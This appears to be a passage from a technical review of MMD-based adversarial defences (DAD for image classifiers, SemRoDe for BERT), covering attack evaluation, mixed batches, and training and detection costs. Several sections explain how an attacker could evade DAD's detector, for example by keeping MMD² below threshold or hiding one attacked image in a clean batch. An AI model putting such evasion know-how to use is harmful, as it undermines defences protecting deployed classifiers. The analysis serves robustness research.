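Random noise hinders an attacker because the gradient from one random draw may not apply to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging the gradient over multiple draws (20 in these tests) before each PGD step. The attack took 200 steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack for the adversarially trained baselines because those networks had already seen PGD examples in training, which inflates their accuracy under PGD. They attacked DAD with both AutoAttack and PGD+EOT and reported the lower accuracy. This is a reasonable rule, but in their threshold experiment on CIFAR-10, DAD's accuracy was 72.2% under AutoAttack and 67.0% under PGD+EOT. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and normally gives the lower figure. The defence may therefore be interfering with AutoAttack,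 and a better attack might lower DAD's accuracy further.

Purification defences have lost large leads this way before. Under the older attack, which ignores the denoiser when calculating the gradient, the best diffusion baseline was 88.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, slightly above DAD's 87.1%. PGD+EOT lowered accuracy to 55.8% for the baseline and 67.5% for DAD.

### How the adaptive attack handled the detector

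An attacker who knows how DAD works can defeat it by finding perturbations that the denoiser does not remove, or by keeping the batch's MMD² below the threshold so that the images reach the classifier without denoising.

The published attack tries the first but works against the second. At each step, it computes the MMD² between the attacked images and their originals. If the value is below 0.05, it calculates the gradient through the classifier alone, and otherwise through the denoiser and the classifier together. In both cases, it then changes the images to *raise* the sum

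$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 + 0.01\,L_{\text{ce}}.$$

The attack raises both the cross-entropy, which causes errors, and MMD², which makes the batch easier to detect and has 100 times the weight. Only the cross-entropy matters in the first step, because the attacked images still equal their originals and the paired MMD² estimate and its gradient are both zero. After that, much of the change to the images may make the batch easier to detect rather than cause errors.

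An attack on the detector would lower MMD² while raising the classifier's loss, and the ImageNet results suggest that a small reduction in MMD² might be enough. When Zhang and colleagues raised the detector's threshold from 0.025 to 0.030, DAD's robust accuracy fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. The attacked batches therefore had an MMD² between those two values, even though that attack was pushing it up. DAD's actual threshold on ImageNet is 0.02, so an attacker who could lower MMD² by a fifth to a third while still fooling the classifier would face almost no defence.

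As explained earlier, Zhang and colleagues' argument that such an attack would limit its own damage doesn't apply to MMD, so only an experiment could show whether the attack succeeds.

The attack's threshold is also a problem, because the printed algorithm uses 0.05 to choose which route to attack, while the CIFAR-10 defence uses 0.5 to choose which route the images take. With an MMD² of 0.2, for example, the attack would target the denoiser, but DAD would send the batch past it. If the attack used the printed value on ImageNet, where MMD² stayed below 0.030, it never calculated a gradient through the denoiser, and the 53.9% comes from a test that did not attack the denoiser directly.

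Under ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall length of the perturbation, DAD's accuracy against PGD+EOT on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.4% with a threshold of 0.10 to 84.4% with a threshold of 0.50. A higher threshold lets more batches skip the denoiser, so it shouldn't make the defence stronger. Here too, the attack was probably optimized for one route while the images took the other. The main results use the 84.4% figure, which puts DAD just ahead of the best baseline at 83.6%. With 73.4%, it would have trailed five of the six baselines.

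It is also unclear whether DAD adds noise at test time. The attack adds Gaussian noise before the denoiser, as in training, but the formula for DAD's test-time output does not. If the deployed defence follows that formula, the attacker has averaged over randomness the defence doesn't have and optimized for noisier inputs than the denoiser receives.

DAD held up well against images made to fool other networks without access to the classifier under test. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was between 80% and 82% on PGD+EOT images made against four other networks, and raising ε from 8/255 to 12/255 lowered it by about a point at most. These tests are easier than an attack on DAD itself, but they suggest that the denoiser removes perturbations it hasn't seen in training, since accuracy was only about three to five points below the 85.1% DAD reached on clean images.

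No independent team appears to have re-tested DAD, so its robust accuracy is best treated as an upper estimate until someone attacks the detector directly.

### What happens when a batch is only partly adversarial

DAD makes one decision for the whole batch, so attacked images can go undetected when mixed with clean ones. By the mixture rule, if a share η of the batch is adversarial, its MMD² is η² times that of a fully adversarial batch. Zhang's talk describes the statistic as 0 for identical distributions and 1 for different ones. On that scale, a batch with 10% attacked images would score 0.01 and one with 30% would score 0.09.

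Zhang and colleagues tested mixed batches on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on all the images together. The table compares their results with two calculations. The first assumes that DAD denoises the whole batch and the classifier then labels 85.1% of the clean images and 67.5% of the attacked ones correctly. The second assumes that the batch skips the denoiser and the classifier labels 94.2% of the clean images and none of the attacked ones correctly.

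| Share attacked | Reported for DAD | If denoised | If not denoised | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.2% | 83.3% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 81.6% | 75.3% | 83.4% |
| 30% | 81.8% | 79.8% | 65.9% | 80.8% |
| 50% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 47.1% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 63.4% |

From 30% upwards, the reported accuracy is within 2 points of the accuracy calculated for denoised batches. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the detector classifies these batches as adversarial. Accuracy then declines slowly because the denoiser makes more mistakes on attacked images than on clean ones.

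Zhang and colleagues say that the detector often mistakes a batch for clean when 10% or 20% of its images are attacked. The steep fall in accuracy over this range fits this explanation, since the attacked images in those batches reach an undefended classifier. But the reported accuracies are higher than either calculation allows, so many of the attacked images that skipped the denoiser must have failed to fool the classifier. If every batch with 10% attacked images skipped the denoiser, the classifier would have to get about 65% of the attacked images right to reach the reported overall accuracy.

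This is probably because the attack had optimized those images to defeat the denoiser. An attacker who expected to go undetected would target only the classifier, and accuracy could then fall to the values in the "not denoised" column. At a 20% share, DAD would then be less accurate than all six baselines.

The published threshold of 0.5 doesn't fit these results either. MMD² can be at most 2 for a fully attacked batch and at most 0.18 when 30% of the images are attacked, so DAD should not have denoised those batches. A threshold of 0.05 fits much better. If MMD² is 1 for a fully attacked batch, it exceeds 0.05 once about 22% of the images are attacked, but doesn't reach 0.5 until about 71% are.

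The problem is worst for a lone attacker. One attacked image in a batch of 100 produces 0.01% of the full MMD², too little for any usable threshold to detect. That image goes to the classifier without denoising, and the attacker succeeds about as often as against an undefended network. DAD's robust accuracy therefore applies to an attacker who controls much of the batch. A public service that receives images from many users would often face attackers who control only a small part of it.

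### How much does MMD contribute to training?

Nobody has isolated the effect of the MMD term on the denoiser. The ablations in the *DDAD* paper vary the batch size, the share of attacked images, the threshold, the Gaussian noise and the detector, but none trains the denoiser with cross-entropy alone. Such a denoiser would still learn from attacked images and their labels, which is adversarial training applied to a network in front of the classifier. This training could account for much of DAD's robustness without any distribution matching.

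Zhang and colleagues also combined DAD with four adversarially trained classifiers. On fully attacked batches, robust accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points, depending on the classifier and batch size. The extra components can therefore help a classifier that is already robust, but the gain comes from the denoiser as a whole, not from its MMD term alone.

Zhang and colleagues took the denoiser's network from a 2018 defence, which trained it to reduce the distance between the high-level features of each attacked image and those of its clean original. They also don't compare this pairwise loss with MMD on the same network, under the same noise and attacks, which would show whether matching distributions works better than matching pairs. A 2023 defence had already added ordinary MMD to a denoiser's training loss. Zhang and colleagues distinguish DAD by its tuned kernel, but they don't report how the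 denoiser performs with an untuned one.

The evidence for MMD as a detector is more direct. Removing the detector while keeping the denoiser lowered accuracy on clean data by 9 points, so MMD helps DAD avoid unnecessary denoising when whole batches are clean.

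## What does the objective cost in computation and in data?

Adding MMD to a training loss takes almost no extra computation. Most of the running time goes into generating attacks and passing the adversarial examples through the network. MMD also needs large enough batches, because small ones give noisy estimates, and a defence that uses it as a detector must collect a batch of inputs before it can test them.

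### The arithmetic of one training step

MMD compares every point with every other point, so doubling the batch quadruples the work. For a batch of 128 clean and 128 adversarial images, the three averages in the formula cover three 128 × 128 tables of similarities, or 49,152 kernel values. Each value requires the distance between two vectors of ResNet-18's 512 features, which takes 512 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). The total is about 25 million multiply-adds, and the tables fill 0.2 MB of memory.

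The network requires far more computation than MMD. Summed over its layers, the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 performs about 0.56 billion multiply-adds per image, or 71 billion for one forward pass on 128 images, which is 2,800 times as many as MMD. Each step of a PGD attack runs the network forward and then backward, and the backward pass takes at least about as much computation as the forward pass. Ten steps on 128 images therefore take at least 1.4 trillion multiply-adds, some 56,000 times as many as MMD. Including the gradient might triple the computation for MMD, which makes no practical difference.

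MMD's computation grows with the square of the batch size, while the network's grows only in proportion to it, so MMD would need as much computation as the network if the batch were large enough. With 512 features, it would match one forward pass on the clean images at a batch of about 360,000, seven times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Kernels on raw pixels need more computation because each image has 150,528 values at the usual ImageNet resolution. For a batch of 128, they need 7.4 billion multiply-adds, which is still less than 2% of the computation in a forward pass on the clean images through ResNet-50.

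Memory becomes a problem before arithmetic does. For all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, one table of pairwise similarities has 2.5 billion entries and takes 10 GB in single precision (four bytes per number). A program can avoid storing the table by summing its entries in pieces. But every weight update changes the features, so computing the exact MMD for each update would require running the network on all the clean and attacked images again.

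### Measured training times

Formento and colleagues timed SemRoDe and seven alternatives on BERT with the MR film reviews, training for seven epochs (passes through the data).

| Method | Generating attacks | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 365 | 365 |
| Data augmentation | 494 | 396 | 890 |
| Adversarial training | 473 | 691 | 1,164 |
| SemRoDe (MMD) | 537 | 694 | 1,231 |
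| A2T | 2,655 | 670 | 3,325 |
| DSRM | – | 883 | 883 |
| FreeLB++ | – | 4,648 | 4,648 |
| InfoBERT | – | 5,404 | 5,404 |

The published table lists this as "GPU time" without a unit, but seconds are the only plausible reading. Seven epochs of 8,500 reviews in 365 seconds is about 160 reviews a second, a normal speed for BERT on the graphics processors (GPUs) they used. Minutes would imply fewer than three reviews a second.

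Training took 694 seconds with SemRoDe and 691 seconds with ordinary adversarial training, a difference too small to interpret. Data augmentation, adversarial training and SemRoDe all used TextFooler to attack a tenth of the reviews, yet their generation times ranged from 473 to 537 seconds, a variation of up to 14% for nearly the same job.

The comparison may also be confounded. The frozen layers in SemRoDe's published settings should have removed most of the backward pass and made training much faster. The timed run may have trained every layer, or the code may have computed unused gradients. Computing MMD is unlikely to have offset the time saved. For 64 clean and 64 attacked sentences with 768 features each, it takes about 9 million multiply-adds, less than a thousandth of what BERT uses to process one 128-token sentence.

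Both methods took nearly twice as long to train as the undefended model. Formento and colleagues attribute the extra time to the batch of attacked sentences that the network also processes at each training step. Any defence that trains on separate adversarial examples has to process this extra batch, whether or not it uses MMD.

Generating attacks accounts for 44% of SemRoDe's total time. SemRoDe limits this time by attacking only 850 reviews, once each, at about 0.6 seconds per review. Repeating the attack in every epoch would raise the total to about 4,450 seconds, close to that of FreeLB++. FreeLB++ and InfoBERT are slow because they shift the word embeddings by 30 and 15 gradient steps per training update, respectively, while DSRM takes one step. A2T, which also trains on word substitutions, attacked about twice as much of the data as SemRoDe and used a slower search.

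Zhang and colleagues report the time to train DAD, covering both the kernel and the denoiser.

| Dataset and classifier | GPUs | Batch size | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2 × A100 | 500 | 28 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 2 × A100 | 500 | 56 minutes | 6.3 GB |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 × A100 | 128 | 9 hours 53 minutes | 97.4 GB |

Tuning the kernel usually took less than a minute on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the remaining time was split between generating attacks and training the denoiser. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger WideResNet added 27 minutes, doubling the total, but barely changed the kernel arithmetic, so the extra time must have gone into running the classifier.

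The times exclude training the classifier, because DAD starts with one that is already trained. The ImageNet run used only 100 images per class, about 8% of the training set. If time grows in proportion to the number of images, the full set would take around five days on the same hardware. Zhang and colleagues say that DAD trains more efficiently than adversarial training and runs faster than diffusion purification. Both claims are plausible, but the paper gives no times for the other two methods.

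### Noise from small batches

A batch is a small sample, so its average in the kernel's space differs from the true mean embedding. For a Gaussian kernel, the typical distance between them is $\sqrt{(1-\bar a)/n}$, where $\bar a$ is the average kernel value between two points and $n$ is the number of points. With 128 points and $\bar a = 0.5$, the distance is 0.0625. Halving it requires four times as many points and therefore sixteen times as many kernel values.

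MMD may work less well in high dimensions, even though the formula doesn't contain the number of features, because the gap it has to detect may shrink as features are added. Suppose all features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack shifts the mean of one of them by 1. Let σ² be the average squared distance between two points, which is close to the median heuristic. The table gives the true MMD² and the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate for two independent clean batches of 128.

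| Number of features | MMD² | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.0027 | 19 |
| 512 | 0.00059 | 0.00030 | 2 |

The attack is the same in both rows, but with 512 features the gap barely stands out from the noise. Restoring the ratio of 19 would take batches of about 1,200. A kernel that gave more weight to the shifted feature would also help.

The noise also affects the gradient. With a bandwidth this wide, MMD² is nearly proportional to the squared distance between the two average feature vectors, so its gradient pushes the adversarial features along the line between those averages. The attack shifts the average by a distance of 1. Two independent batches of 128 differ by chance by about 0.125 in each feature, which gives a distance of 2.8 over 512 features. Most of the gradient from a single batch therefore points in a random direction.

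Sampling noise in the gradient changes from batch to batch while the true gradient persists, so training can still succeed. Averaging the gradient over eight batches reduces the noise to the same length as the true gradient. This works best if the loss uses an unbiased estimate of MMD². Taking the square root to get MMD itself multiplies the gradient by $1/(2\,\mathrm{MMD})$. That factor is 5 when the estimate of MMD² is 0.01 and 50 when it is 0.0001, so it amplifies noise most in the batches with the smallest estimates. The unbiased estimate can also be negative, in which case it has no real square root.

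Image defences that attack the current batch avoid much of this noise, because the batch also contains the originals and the chance differences between pictures cancel. SemRoDe lacks this cancellation because its attacked sentences come from a separate store. With 64 sentences and 768 features, the same calculation gives a random difference of length 4.9. Real features are correlated, which lowers the effective number of directions. Even so, SemRoDe's gains in accuracy suggest either that word substitutions shift the features far or that averaging over many training steps was enough to overcome the noise.

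### Cheaper estimators

Several estimators avoid computing all the kernel values. Gligić and Farahi, for example, note that mini-batches or random features can approximate the sums in their version of MMD. The table compares how much arithmetic the estimators need for vectors of 512 features. "Noise" is relative to that of the full unbiased estimate when the two distributions are equal. The first figure is for 128 points per sample and the second is for 50,000.

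| Estimator | 128 + 128 points | 50,000 + 50,000 points | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 25 million | 3.8 trillion | – |
| Linear-time | 0.13 million | 51 million | Noise × 11; × 224 |
| Blocks of 16 | 3.1 million | 1.2 billion | Noise × 2.9; × 58 |
| 1,000 random Fourier frequencies | 131 million | 51 billion | Error of about 0.014 in a kernel value at distance σ |
| Nyström, 100 landmarks | 19 million | 5.1 billion | Can miss differences far from the landmarks |

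The linear-time estimator uses each point only once. It splits the data into groups of two clean and two adversarial points, computes four kernel values comparing the points in each group, and averages the results across groups. It needs almost no memory and can process an endless stream of data, so it suits a monitor with plentiful inputs and little computing power. It is a poor fit for training, where each new feature vector takes 0.56 billion multiply-adds to compute and each kernel value takes only 512.

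**Block averaging** computes the full estimate within each small block of data and averages the results. With blocks of size $B$, computation grows as $nB$ instead of $n^2$, and the noise is $\sqrt{(n-1)/(B-1)}$ times that of the full estimate. Training on batches already does something similar, since each step uses one block and the optimizer combines many steps.

Defenders can also end up with smaller blocks by accident. If four GPUs share a batch of 128 and each computes MMD on its own 32 pairs, the noise doubles. Collecting the features on one GPU first avoids this, and the features take up only about half a megabyte.

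**Random Fourier features** replace the kernel with a list of numbers for each point. A Gaussian kernel is the average of $\cos(w\cdot(x-y))$ over random vectors $w$, whose coordinates are normally distributed with variance $1/\sigma^2$. The defender draws $D$ such vectors, computes the cosine and sine of $w\cdot x$ for each vector and each point, and averages these numbers over each sample. MMD² is approximately the squared distance between the two averages, divided by $D$.

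The error in each kernel value shrinks as $1/\sqrt D$. For a batch of 128, this method saves arithmetic only if $D$ is below 192, and at $D = 192$ the error for two points one bandwidth apart is already about 0.03. The method is more useful for large samples, because the averages can accumulate over many batches without storing any points. During training, though, averages from earlier batches go out of date as the weights change. A fixed set of $w$ vectors also does not give a characteristic kernel, so the network could match the two samples on those vectors alone. Drawing new vectors at each step makes this harder.

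The Nyström method chooses a few landmark points from the data and compares every other point only with them. Let $v$ be the vector of each landmark's average similarity to the clean points minus its average similarity to the adversarial points, and let $K$ be the matrix of similarities among the landmarks. The estimate is $v^\top K^{-1}v$, which can't exceed the full biased estimate.

The estimate can be much too low if the adversarial points lie several bandwidths from every landmark, so the defender should choose landmarks from both samples. The method works best when features form a few tight clusters. If two landmarks nearly coincide, inverting $K$ becomes unstable, which makes the method awkward to use in a training loss.

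None of these methods saves noticeable time on an ordinary training batch, because the full estimate takes thousands of times less computation than running the network. They are useful for comparing whole datasets, for instance to check after training whether the gap between adversarial and clean data has closed.

### Waiting for a batch at test time

A classifier trained with MMD can process inputs one at a time, but DAD needs a batch because its detector compares the batch with clean reference images. Zhang and colleagues tried batch sizes from 10 to 110 on CIFAR-10 and found that clean accuracy became stable only at around 100. This is probably because noise in small batches pushes the MMD² of clean images above the threshold, which sends them through the denoiser unnecessarily.

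DAD also added less robust accuracy to adversarially trained classifiers when batches were small. It added 1.1 to 1.6 points with batches of 25, compared with 3 to 5 points with the two largest batch sizes.

One A100 processed CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images in 32 seconds, or 0.32 seconds per batch of 100. A service that receives fewer than about 300 images a second therefore takes longer to fill a batch than to process it. At one image a second, the user who sent the first image in a batch waits 99 seconds for the last image to arrive.

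Zhang and colleagues propose holding inputs in a queue and using smaller batches when traffic is slow. Their example queue of 50 images is below the size at which their results became stable, and smaller batches would make the detector least reliable when traffic is slow. They also mention a statistic that needs fewer images because it measures each one under many small disturbances, but it is slow to compute.

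The wait matters much less when nobody needs an immediate answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest using DAD to clean a dataset before fine-tuning a model on it. In that setting, all the images are available from the start and the batches can be as large as memory allows.
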